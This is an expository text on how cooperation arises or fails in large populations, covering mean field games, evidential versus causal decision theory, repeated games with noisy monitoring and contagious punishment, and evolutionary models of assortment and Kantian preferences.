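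A social optimum from which no player is tempted to deviate is unusual. Carmona and colleagues proved that, in their model, the price of instability is zero only if a slight change in any one player's state would not, on average, affect the others' costs. They also point out that the price of instability can be small even when the price of anarchy is very large. Each player then has little to gain by deviating, but if they all do so, the population can drift towards an equilibrium that is far worse for everyone.

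A p-partial game models what happens when many players deviate. A share p of the population abandons the planner's rule and plays its own equilibrium, while the rest keep following the rule, even though it was designed for full participation and is no longer the best one. In the public goods game, the deviators defect and receive 3(1 − p) dollars each, and the followers receive a dollar less. The deviators therefore get more than the $2 they had at the optimum as long as p is below one third. If p is above two thirds, the followers lose money and would have been better off if everyone had defected.

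The same pattern appears in the isolation game and in an example that Carmona and colleagues solve exactly. Players in that example are penalized for effort and for distance from zero, and again at the end for distance from the mirror image of the average position. The figures for the example assume that players start at position 1, that the game lasts one unit of time, and that the mirror image is as far from zero as the average position is.

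| | Everyone follows the rule | A single deviator | Everyone deviates | Deviators beat the optimum if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game (payoff) | $2 | $3 | $0 | 33% |
| Isolation game (payoff) | 49 cents | 70 cents | 40 cents | 30% |
| Mirror-image game (cost) | 1.088 | 1.066 | 1.113 | 40% |

Carmona and colleagues call the range in the last column free riding, since the deviators benefit from the restraint of those who still follow the rule. They proved that, under the monotonicity condition, the deviators' costs always equal the original optimum at some share p. Below the smallest such share, deviating beats universal cooperation whenever the price of instability is positive. Under a separate concavity condition, deviators do best when very few agents deviate.

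Cooperation can unravel even if players do not understand any of this. In another version, players do not know how many others have deviated and respond to the distribution they last saw. If the same fraction of the remaining followers gives up in every round and the process converges, it reaches the ordinary mean field equilibrium, as if nobody had ever cooperated. In the mirror-image game, the process is sure to converge if the players' influence on one another is weak enough or the game is short enough.

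These results assume that followers keep following regardless of what the deviators do, so a deviator's r with respect to the followers is zero. An evidential decision theorist would question that assumption, because if a follower's reasoning leads it to deviate, other followers who reason the same way will probably deviate too.

Suppose that half of the million agents are copies of one another and the other half always defect. If the copies cooperate, each copy gets 50 cents and each defector gets $1.50. If the copies defect, everyone gets nothing. A cooperating copy earns a dollar less than a defector, but it would not get $1.50 by defecting, because the other copies would defect too. It therefore has an evidential reason to cooperate, and would have one as long as more than a third of the population were copies.

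### Is correlation a reason to act?

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these formulas and still defect. As in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the theorist uses the same probabilities for the others' choices when assessing each option, so r does not affect the comparison. A high r means only that cooperating would be evidence that the others cooperate too.

Philosophers often illustrate the objection with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smokers in that world get cancer more often than non-smokers. Quitting would be welcome evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not lower the risk of cancer, so getting that evidence seems a poor reason to quit.

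Evidential decision theorists commonly answer that an agent should take into account everything it knows, including its own inclinations. Someone who feels the craving already has evidence that they carry the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds no further evidence. This answer is called the tickle defence, after the craving or "tickle" that reveals the gene. If it succeeds, evidential decision theory does not recommend giving up smoking.

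The same answer limits which correlations can support cooperation. Suppose a million agents all had the same upbringing, which was equally likely to have been generous or selfish. Generous agents cooperate with a probability of 90 percent and selfish ones with a probability of 10 percent, and each agent's choice is random and independent of the others' given its upbringing. An agent that doesn't know how it was brought up would take its own cooperation as evidence of a generous upbringing. It would expect 82 percent of the others to cooperate if it did and 18 percent if it didn't, so its r would be 0.64, well above one third. Once it knew it was generous, though, it would expect 90 percent of the others to cooperate whatever it chose, and r would be zero. An evidential decision theorist would then defect, just as it would after hearing the postal worker's forecast.

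A correlation measured by an outside observer may therefore overstate the r that matters for an agent's decision. A survey might find that people with similar backgrounds often make similar choices, but much of that similarity could come from tastes and habits that each person can recognise before choosing. Once those are accounted for, the remaining similarity is in how people deliberate. For an exact copy, r stays at 1 until the agent makes up its mind, because the agent can't infer what its reasoning will conclude from what it knows about itself.

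Causal decision theorists can grant this and still object that the agent cannot affect the copy's decision. Someone who programs a million machines to play the public goods game causes all of their choices, so both theories imply that this person should program them to cooperate. The theories disagree about what one of the machines should do if it is free to reconsider and knows that the others will reconsider in the same way.

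The evidential decision theorist argues that the machine is in much the same position as the planner. Since the machines will all choose alike, none will ever collect the extra dollar for defecting while the others cooperate. The causal decision theorist replies that this follows from the machines' similarity and does not show that any of them controls the rest.

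## Reward and punishment in large anonymous populations

Agents who interact repeatedly have a reason to cooperate that causal decision theorists accept, because defecting today may lead others to defect tomorrow. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every round. Suppose the million agents play the public goods game every day and value a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Each agent then looks roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds ahead, which is about 100 rounds if δ is 0.99.

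Under the simplest threat, everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then everyone defects forever. An agent that cooperates earns $2 a round, worth 2/(1 − δ) dollars in total. An agent that defects earns almost $3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better if δ is above one third, even if r is zero. Wolitzky's (2022) survey of this field, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, notes that the patience needed for this kind of threat to work does not depend on the number of players, provided that everyone can see what everyone else does.

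### One defector in an exact total

Players can sustain cooperation without knowing who defected, as long as they know whether anybody did. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives an example in which a public signal takes one value if everybody cooperated and another if anybody defected. This single bit of information can be enough in a group of any size. An exact count of contributions would also work, because even one defection among a million players would change it.

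In a model with a continuum of players, one player has no weight, so a single defection leaves the share of cooperators at 100 percent. Nobody can react to a defection that does not change the share, so everyone defects. A finite game can therefore sustain full cooperation at every population size while its continuum limit sustains none. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, called this a paradox and showed that it arises generally in a simple strategic setting. They wrote that if the finite and continuum models have radically different equilibria, "this idealization makes little sense".

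The paradox matters for the theory of money. Economists often explain money by saying that strangers cannot trust each other to return favours. Araujo, Camargo and colleagues (2011), in *The Essentiality of Money in Environments with Centralized Trade*, modelled people who meet in random pairs, where one may produce something for the other. They then trade in a central market where they see only prices. If the population is finite, each person's behaviour moves prices a little, so an unexpected price reveals that somebody has deviated. The threat that all trade will then stop can keep people producing for strangers without money. However large the population, the patience this requires stays below a fixed limit.

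### Why noise hides a single defector

These results hold only if the total is exact. Suppose each player's choice goes wrong 1 percent of the time. When all million players try to cooperate, about 10,000 contributions will be missing, typically varying by about 100 from round to round. One deliberate defection adds just one more missing contribution. A signal that anybody had defected would be useless, because it would appear in every round.

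Edward Green studied this problem in 1980 for firms that choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends partly on chance. According to Marchesiani (2022), in *The Essentiality of Money in a Trading Post Economy with Random Matching*, Green found that threats based on the price lose their force as each firm becomes small relative to the market. Green considered only certain trigger strategies, in which firms punish when the price crosses a threshold. Hamid Sabourian extended the result to all strategies in 1990. Both assumed that a small change in the distribution of actions has only a small effect on the probabilities of different signals.

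Levine and Pesendorfer considered a large player facing many small anonymous ones, as when a bidder tries to take over a company with many shareholders. In their model, players observe the outcome with some noise. The noise may shrink as the population size N grows, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/N for the finite game to approach the continuum. One player's effect on the average is of order 1/N, so noise that shrank faster would eventually leave a single deviation visible. Independent mistakes easily meet the condition because they make the average fluctuate by order 1/√N.

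### A limit on average influence

A player's influence is the amount by which its action can change the probability of a collective outcome. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* proves that when players' actions are noisy, simple majority rule maximizes their average influence. If N other voters each toss a fair coin, the chance that they tie, so that one more vote decides the result, is about √(2/(πN)), or about one in 1,250 when N is a million. If one person decided everything, that person's influence would be 1, but the average would be only about one in a million.

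The limit is higher when there is less noise. For an error rate of ε, Wolitzky gives it as of order 1/√(ε(1 − ε)N), so it still shrinks towards zero as N grows. This restricts how much a threat can deter. In the public goods game, an agent with a δ of 0.99 has about $198 of future cooperation to lose. If defecting raises the chance of losing this by 0.0008, the expected loss is about 16 cents, which is less than the dollar the agent saves by defecting.

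In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (1998), Drew Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer let the large player observe each small player separately. The small players still become negligible if the observations are noisy and the large player has a limited number of possible responses. A government that could choose only between two tax rates, for example, could not respond separately to each of a million people.

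### Contagious punishment among strangers

Players who see no total can do better if each sees what one other person does. In Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), a population splits into random pairs each round to play the prisoner's dilemma, and players learn nothing about their partner's identity or past. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects from then on.

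One defection therefore spreads like an infection. The defector's partner defects in the next round, which causes another player to start defecting, so the number of defectors at first doubles each round. Growth slows once defectors start to meet each other. A cooperator remains one only if its partner also cooperates, so on average the share of cooperators is roughly squared each round. In a population of a million, about 1,000 people defect after 10 rounds, 65 percent after 20, and nearly everyone after 24.

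Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, showed that the original defector's payoff depends on its contact rate, the discounted share of future rounds in which it expects to meet a cooperator. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it earns $5 in those rounds and $1 in the others. Cooperation earns a steady $3, so defecting is not worthwhile if the contact rate is below one half. Approximating the spread by repeated squaring gives the patience this requires:

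| Players | Rounds until most players defect | Lowest δ that deters a first defection | Rounds a player must look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.930 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.965 | 29 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 0.977 | 43 |

According to Wolitzky, contagion deters a first defection if (1 − δ) log N is small enough, where δ is the discount factor and N is the population size. If the population is a thousand times larger, players need to look only about 14 rounds further ahead.

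The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Somebody who has just met a defector might prefer to keep cooperating, because retaliating would speed up a collapse that will hurt them too. Kandori solved this by making the loss from cooperating with a defector very large. Camera and Gioffré calculated a loss that is always large enough and is proportional to the population. With Hofstadter's other payoffs unchanged, that loss would be almost $2 million for a million players, although a much smaller one can be enough if defecting against a cooperator is tempting.

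Ellison's solution was a random number that everybody sees at the start of each round. If the number is high enough, all players go back to cooperating. Retaliation then does less lasting damage, so players are more willing to retaliate. But a first defection also does less damage, so players must be more patient to resist defecting first. Ellison also showed that cooperation is possible without the random number, and that it can survive small amounts of noise.

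Whether an error rate counts as small depends on the size of the population. With an error rate of 1 percent, 10,000 of a million players would defect by accident in the first round, and under permanent punishment almost everyone would be defecting within ten rounds. A few players who always defect would have a similar effect. Wolitzky argues that once a model allows for even a small chance of such players, strangers cannot rely on collective punishment and need personal sanctions, which require a good deal of information and communication.

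Personal sanctions may not be enough either. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, showed that voluntary contributions to a public good are impossible in large populations when some players might never contribute, even if the group can direct monetary rewards to individuals. The result applies when those players do better than the population's average, as in the public goods game, where a defector gets 3x dollars and the average player gets 2x.

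### Population size, patience and information

A noisy total fails where contagion works partly because it contains so little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) measure this by channel capacity, the most that a signal can reveal about what the players did. A yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most one bit, however many players there are. If every player watches one partner, or a website publishes a rating for every seller, the capacity grows in proportion to the population.

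They proved that if players' errors are independent, then in any equilibrium the amount that players could gain by deviating in a single round, averaged over players and over the course of the game, is at most

K√(δC/((1 − δ)N))

where K depends on the error rate and the range of payoffs. In the public goods game, anyone who cooperates could save about a dollar by defecting, so this also limits how much cooperation there can be. If C stays fixed while the population grows a thousandfold, the limit stays the same only if players look about a thousand times further ahead. If C grows with the population, they need not look any further. The result holds however the information is divided among the players.

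The necessary condition for cooperation is also nearly sufficient. Suppose an auditor checks a random 1 percent of players in each round and publishes what they did. A defector has a 1 percent chance of being checked, so a punishment of more than $100 will deter a player from defecting to save a dollar, whatever the size of the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that random audits can sustain cooperation if the number of rounds players look ahead is large compared with (N log N)/C, which differs from the necessary condition only by the factor log N.

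Audits work because the punishment falls on the player who defected. Punishing everyone together is far less effective. Suppose a million players, with an error rate of 1 percent, all defect forever once the number of missing contributions in a round passes some threshold. If the threshold were 10,000, errors alone would end cooperation within a few rounds. A player who expects $2 a round from cooperation will give up a dollar to protect it only if defecting would raise the risk of collapse by about half, which requires a threshold of about 15,000. But the chance that a single defection would then trigger the collapse is less than one in 10^400, so players would have to care about payoffs more than 10^400 rounds ahead. In a group of ten with the same error rate, where any missing contribution triggers punishment, a δ of 0.29 is enough.

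Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if rewards and punishments move all players' payoffs together, the number of rounds that players must look ahead to sustain cooperation grows almost exponentially with the population, even if everyone's actual contribution is public. They note that large groups that cooperate tend to punish individuals. For example, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers has more than 7,000 members, who make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each member's sales and can fine those who break its rules, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms.

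### What an aggregate model has to include

To predict whether cooperation will last, a model needs to specify not only the share of players who cooperate but also what players observe, how noisy it is, whether they can respond to individuals, and how far ahead they look. For example, suppose two populations of a million players have the same payoffs and start with the same share of cooperators, but players in one see only a noisy total, while players in the other each have a public rating. Only the population with ratings can sustain cooperation if players are realistically patient.

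An aggregate model must also let a single player affect the aggregate. Squaring the share of cooperators describes contagion well if the process starts with one defector in a million. But in a continuum, one defector leaves the share at exactly 100 percent, and repeated squaring never changes it. The usual mean field approach, in which each player takes the distribution as fixed, excludes by assumption the threat that one defection will spread.

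An aggregate can carry enough information to sustain cooperation if it covers few enough people. Araujo and colleagues found that, with random shocks to production, large populations trading a fixed number of goods could not achieve the best outcome, however patient people were. But sufficiently patient people could still achieve it if the number of goods grew with the population, which limited the number of traders per good. Each price then reflected the behaviour of a small group, in which one person's deviation could still be noticeable.

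None of these mechanisms is available to agents who never interact, because they cannot observe each other's defections, report them or retaliate. Patience and better monitoring therefore make no difference.

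## Evolutionary dynamics and assortment

Cooperation can also spread without anyone reasoning about it. In evolutionary game theory, each individual follows a strategy that it has inherited or copied, and strategies that earn more become more common. One model in this field gives a condition for cooperation that looks almost exactly like the evidential one.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that n_i individuals use strategy i, and that each produces copies of itself at a rate equal to its payoff, f_i. Their number then grows by n_i f_i per unit of time, while the whole population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff, f̄. The strategy's share of the population, x_i, therefore changes at the rate

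dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄)

In the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. Strategies can spread by imitation as well as reproduction. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) shows that people who copy a random member of the population whenever their payoff falls below a randomly drawn aspiration level can follow the same equation, apart from its speed.

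If the population contains only cooperators, with share x, and defectors, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, and a cooperator loses c so that its partner gains b. Everyone has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator, so the average payoff is bx − c for cooperators and bx for defectors. Cooperators always do worse by c, so they vanish from any starting share below 100 percent. The size of b makes no difference, because both types are equally likely to receive it. If c is 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99 percent to 1 percent in about nine units of time.

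Dividing the population into groups does not by itself change this. In *Evolution of Social Behavior*, Bergstrom (2002) considers groups that form, reproduce and then dissolve into the general population, from which new groups form. He proves that universal defection is the only stable outcome if a prisoner's dilemma among a group's founders determines how many offspring each has, and cooperators are no more likely than defectors to have cooperative companions. Groups with many cooperators grow faster, but defectors are just as likely to be in them and do better there than the cooperators.

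Groups that stay together for several generations can give a different result. John Maynard Smith imagined mice living in haystacks, with two mice founding each haystack. In a mixed haystack, the aggressive mouse's descendants eliminate those of the timid one. But two timid founders leave 1 + K times as many descendants as two aggressive ones. Timid mice spread if their share of the population is above 1/K. For example, if timid pairs leave three times as many descendants (K = 2), timid mice must start as more than half the population. If K is below 1, they always die out.

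Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel found something similar for public goods games in groups of any size. If the groups last long enough, a population of cooperators and a population of defectors are both stable. By the time such a group breaks up, most of its members share an ancestor and therefore a strategy, so cooperators mostly live with cooperators.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Assortment is the tendency of agents with the same strategy to meet each other more often than chance would produce. In the simplest model, an individual meets its own type for certain with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then has a cooperative partner with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a defector with probability (1 − a)x. The difference is a, whatever the value of x. Cooperators therefore earn ab − c more than defectors, and

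dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ab − c)

Cooperation spreads whenever ab > c. If b is $3 and c is $1, it spreads when a is above one third. This condition is Hamilton's rule. Biologists usually write it as rb > c, where r is the coefficient of relatedness, the probability that a rare gene in one relative is also present in the other. The coefficient is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins, so with these payoffs selection would favour helping a sibling but not a cousin.

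Bergstrom defines an index of assortativity, a(x), as the expected share of cooperators among those a cooperator meets, minus the expected share among those a defector meets. This has the same form as the definition of decision correlation. In a public goods game in groups of N, Bergstrom finds that cooperators gain on defectors when ab > c − b/N. This is the evidential condition with a in place of r, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/N that hardly matters in large groups.

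Many explanations of cooperation may depend on assortment. *Evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas with assortative interactions* argues that kin selection, reciprocity and population structure all work by making individuals with the same strategy interact more often than they would at random. This does not explain the source of the assortment, which affects how much of it there is.

In Bergstrom's model of partner choice, for example, everyone carries a visible but unreliable label. All prefer a partner who looks cooperative, so people end up paired with others who have the same label. Suppose the labels are right 80 percent of the time, b is $3 and c is $1. If half the population cooperates, a is 0.36, which is enough for cooperators to gain. If only 1 percent cooperates, a is about 0.02, because most of those who look cooperative are mislabelled defectors. Cooperators gain only while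 their share is between one third and two thirds. A population that starts in that range or above it settles at two thirds, and one that starts below it ends with no cooperators. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, found that the index behaves differently again if players consider their own strategies.

So although the condition ab > c does not mention the share of cooperators, that share can still matter by changing a.

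### Skyrms's link to evidential decision theory

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that biologists and decision theorists were making the same calculation. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), he argued that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of evidential decision theory.

With random pairing, a strategy's expected payoff is an average over possible types of partner, weighted by their shares of the population. The weights are the same for every strategy, as they are for every option in causal decision theory. With assortment, the weights must be the probabilities of meeting each type given one's own strategy, just as Jeffrey's theory weights outcomes by their probabilities given the act.

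If 20 percent of the population cooperates and a is one half, cooperators meet other cooperators 60 percent of the time, and defectors meet cooperators 10 percent of the time. The benefit is again $3 and the cost $1.

| | Average payoff to cooperators | Average payoff to defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Using the population share (20%) for both | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| Using the share each type actually meets | $0.80 | $0.30 |

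Only the second row gives the two types' actual payoffs, so cooperators spread even though defecting would yield more against any given partner. Selection can therefore favour a strategy that causal decision theory would reject for a player with the same payoffs.

### Partly Kantian preferences

Humans choose whether to cooperate or defect according to their preferences, rather than being programmed to do one or the other in each game. Selection may therefore act on the preferences. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would survive.

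In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs to play a game. Each player has a private utility function, which could be selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality or almost anything else. Players choose whatever maximises their own utility, given correct beliefs about how often they will meet each type. Their reproductive success, however, depends only on the game's material payoff, π. Alger and Weibull found that selection favours a player they call homo moralis, whose utility from playing strategy s against a partner's strategy t is

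u(s, t) = (1 − κ)π(s, t) + κπ(s, s)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the payoff the player would get if the partner used the same strategy, which recalls Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The weight κ is the player's degree of morality. A player with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 ignores what the partner is expected to do.

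Evolution favours a degree of morality that equals the index of assortativity among rare mutants. If a few mutants play s in a population that plays t, each mutant meets another mutant with probability a and a resident otherwise. Its average payoff is (1 − a)π(s, t) + aπ(s, s), which is the utility function above with κ = a. If residents already maximise this quantity, no mutant strategy can do better.

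The proof that these preferences are stable assumes that homo moralis has only one best response to its own equilibrium behaviour, and it covers only mutants who would behave differently. Alger and Weibull also showed that if mutants committed to any possible strategy can appear, selection can displace a type whose only equilibrium strategy is one homo moralis would not choose. Selfishness is therefore stable under random matching but often unstable when there is assortment.

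In the game where a cooperator loses c and its partner gains b, homo moralis cooperates when κb > c. With Hofstadter's payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, homo moralis always defects if κ is at most one quarter and always cooperates if κ is at least two thirds. Between those values, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is two thirds when κ is one half.

The predicted degree of morality between siblings is also one half. If each child inherits its values from one parent at random, a child with a rare new value has about an even chance of sharing it with a sibling. Assortment among strangers is usually weaker. Alger and Weibull imagine graduating classes of about 100 business students. A teacher occasionally changes what a class learns about business ethics, and the change influences 40 students on average. If half of all business partnerships are between classmates, then a is about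 0.2. The theory also implies that the same person could be highly moral at home and nearly selfish in a market, and that people who can recognise members of their own group would be more moral towards them than towards outsiders.

Homo moralis has the same mathematical form as a player in the λ-interpolated games of Carmona and colleagues, except that it responds to one partner instead of the population's distribution. In those games, λ was an incentive that a government might set, whereas here selection determines κ. This comparison is based on the two formulas, and neither group of researchers makes it.

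Kantian preferences also differ from altruism. Suppose that two players get nothing if they choose the same action, but if they choose different actions, the one who chose A gets $2 and the one who chose B gets $1. A fully Kantian visitor comes to a country where everyone plays A. The visitor chooses each action half the time, because that would be best if both players used the same rule. On average, this earns the visitor 50 cents and the partner $1. A selfish visitor or an altruist would play B, which earns the visitor $1 and the partner $2. Both players earn less with the Kantian visitor because the visitor chooses as if the partner would follow the same rule, when the partner is certain to play A.

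*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem behind this result and a way to repair it, but shows that the theorem fails again if players may randomise in equilibrium or coordinate on playing different roles. If they may randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The case for specifically Kantian preferences therefore depends on which equilibria one allows.

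### Frequencies of encounters and beliefs about decisions

Bergstrom summarises his version of the result as a "semi-Kantian" rule, under which an agent should act as if it believed that its partner will copy its action with probability a and otherwise behave like a random member of the population. A selfish evidential decision theorist who held that belief would act the same way. But decision correlation is a belief held by a deliberating agent, and it can differ from assortment, which is a frequency of encounters that an outside observer could count.

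They coincide for an agent that regards itself as a random member of the population and knows nothing about its own strategy until it acts. By cooperating, such an agent learns that it is a cooperator, and so that its partner probably is too. As in the tickle defence, an agent that already knows its type learns nothing from acting. In the example with 20 percent cooperators, a cooperator that knows its type expects a 60 percent chance that its partner will cooperate, whatever it does itself. Its r is zero, so an evidential decision theorist in its place would defect. Cooperators would still earn 50 cents more than defectors on average, because selection depends on whom they meet, not on what they know. High assortment therefore doesn't by itself give an agent an evidential reason to cooperate.

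Correlation can also exist without assortment. Two exact copies in regions of space that never interact may have an r of 1, but neither can affect how many descendants the other leaves, so selection cannot favor cooperation between them. Any inclination they have to cooperate with each other must be a by-product of something else, such as a general habit of reasoning that was useful in local interactions.

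Selection also differs from decision-making because it depends on how well individuals do relative to one another, while an agent making a decision compares its own options. In the public goods game played in pairs, where each contribution costs $1 and returns $1.50 to each player, a player always gains 50 cents by contributing. Yet in a mixed pair the defector gets $1.50 and the contributor 50 cents. If those two were the whole population, the defector's strategy would take over, even though the defector would have earned 50 cents more by contributing. In a large population of short-lived random pairs, contributors spread, because they raise their own payoff and most of their competitors are in other pairs. The biologist David Sloan Wilson called such behaviour weak altruism, while Alan Grafen preferred "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

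The success of cooperators under assortment doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist with selfish aims and a causal one with Kantian preferences do equally well under selection if they behave alike. Alger and Weibull's players are of the second kind, since they take the partner's strategy as given and cooperate because they care about doing what would be right if both did it.

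### How closely a finite population follows the equation

The replicator equation treats the population as infinite, so chance plays no part in it. Benaïm and Weibull compared equations of this kind with a finite process in which one randomly chosen individual at a time may change strategy. If there are N individuals, N such opportunities occur per unit of time. They proved that over any fixed period, once N is large enough, the probability that some strategy's share ever strays from the equation's prediction by ε or more is at most

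2m e^(−kε²N)

where m is the number of shares that can vary independently, and k is a constant that does not depend on N. The bound falls very quickly. If it were 2 percent for 1,000 individuals, it would be 0.02 percent for 2,000 and about 2 in 10^20 for 10,000. But it is less demanding to ask for a rough match than a close one, and halving ε requires four times as many individuals for the same bound.

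The bound applies only to a fixed period. In the model with visible labels, the equation predicts that two thirds of the population will cooperate forever. But if individuals change strategy only by copying others, a finite population will eventually lose one of the strategies by chance, and nobody will be left to copy it from. Benaïm and Weibull call this possibility metastability and add that it may have little practical importance in large populations, because the time until a strategy is lost grows exponentially with N.

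The equation can mislead much sooner when a strategy is rare. What happens to a single mutant in a population of a million depends heavily on chance, but the equation treats changes in its share as deterministic.

### Tit-for-tat and the one-third rule

A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose pairs play Hofstadter's game for ten rounds, and everyone uses either tit-for-tat or constant defection. Two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector loses the first round, and both defect afterwards, so the tit-for-tat player gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Two defectors get 10 each.

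If x is the share using tit-for-tat, its average payoff is 9 + 21x, and a defector's is 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat earns more when x is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. Below that threshold, its share falls to zero under the replicator equation, so tit-for-tat cannot spread from a lone cooperator in a very large population. A little assortment would remove this barrier, since rare tit-for-tat players would do better than defectors if they met each other just 5 percent of the time.

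Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that a lone tit-for-tat player can have an advantage even without assortment. In their model, one individual reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. An individual's fitness is 1 − w plus w times its average payoff, where w is the strength of selection. Eventually everyone uses the same strategy. If strategies did not affect fitness, a single mutant's strategy would take over with probability 1/N, since all N individuals would be equally likely to become the common ancestor. They say that selection favours the mutant if its strategy takes over with probability greater than 1/N.

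Under weak selection in a large population, this happens if the threshold share is below one third. The rule follows from their formula for the chance of a takeover, which weights the mutants' advantage at each share x in proportion to 1 − x. Early stages therefore count for more than late ones, and the weighted average share is one third. Because the advantage is linear in x, we only need to compare what the two strategies earn when a third of the population uses tit-for-tat. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat then earns 16 and constant defection about 11.3. Their condition for smaller populations holds with four players but narrowly fails with three.

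Being favoured does not mean that the mutant is likely to succeed. Setting w to 0.001 in their formula gives these results for the ten-round game:

| Population | Chance that one tit-for-tat player's strategy takes over, relative to 1/N |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 5.0 times |
| 100,000 | 0.9 times |
| 1,000,000 | About 10^−11 times |

In a population of 100, the lone cooperator has a 1.2 percent chance of taking over instead of 1 percent. In a population of a million, it has almost no chance, because luck alone will not spread its strategy beyond the roughly 59,000 users it needs. The one-third rule applies to large populations only if selection becomes weaker as they grow. If the strength of selection stays fixed, the replicator equation's prediction holds again, and cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size.

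### Mutation and the very long run

The models above follow a mutant until its strategy takes over or disappears. If mutations keep occurring, the population occasionally moves from one equilibrium to another. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the mutation rate approaches zero.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that this test greatly reduces the number of possible outcomes. In symmetric games with two strategies, each of which is the only best response to itself, it selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose strategy earns more when the population is split evenly between the two. Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion that year with a model in which people respond to a small sample of past play.

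The argument compares the number of mutations needed to move between the two equilibria. In a population of 1,700 playing the ten-round game, about 100 players must switch at nearly the same time to move the population from constant defection to tit-for-tat, but about 1,600 must switch to move it back. If each switch has a small probability ε, the two events have probabilities of roughly ε^100 and ε^1600. As ε shrinks, the population therefore spends almost all its time cooperating. This conclusion could be wrong if players experimented much more often under one equilibrium than under the other.

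Long-run selection can favour the worse outcome. In a stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. Hunting stag yields more on average than hunting hare only if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag. Establishing the stag hunt takes more mutations than ending it, so in the long run nearly everyone hunts hare and gets 3 instead of 4.

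The long run may also be too long to matter. With a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the chance that 100 of the 1,700 players switch in the same period is less than one in 10^130. The wait can be far shorter if players interact only with neighbours on a network.

Neither small populations nor continual mutation helps cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with random matching. If a cooperator loses c to give its partner b, Nowak and colleagues' condition for a single mutant fails at every population size. Long-run selection under continual mutation cannot favor cooperation either, because universal defection is the only equilibrium. Small populations and continual mutation do help tit-for-tat, because repetition gives it an equilibrium of its own, but agents who will never meet do not play repeated rounds.

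## Correlated decisions do not average out

Large populations are predictable when their members decide independently, because random differences between their decisions tend to cancel out. Propagation of chaos and Kalai's robustness results both depend on this independence. An agent with an evidential reason to cooperate cannot rely on such cancelling. It has that reason only because other agents' decisions are correlated with its own, and the same correlation keeps the total amount of cooperation uncertain.

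### How correlation spreads the total

Suppose that N agents each cooperate with probability p. Suppose also that one agent's beliefs about the group, itself included, are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two members would not change any of the probabilities. Exchangeability does for beliefs what anonymity does for payoffs. Every pair of choices then has the same correlation coefficient, and for yes-or-no choices that coefficient equals r. Adding up the variances of the N choices and the covariances of all the pairs gives the variance of the share who cooperate:

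p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

The table gives the standard deviation of the share, in percentage points, when p is one half.

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 28.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 28.9 |

Without correlation, a population of a million is a hundred times as predictable as one of a hundred. With a correlation (r) of only 0.01, a million agents are about as predictable as a hundred independent ones, and adding more agents makes almost no difference.

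The expression in brackets also appears in the evidential condition for cooperating, where it is the amount by which an agent should raise its estimate of the share if it cooperates rather than defects. The variance formula is ordinary probability theory, and the link to evidential reasoning comes from comparing the two expressions. In the public goods game, cooperating requires an r of about one third, so an agent that thinks cooperation and defection equally likely must accept a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points in the share.

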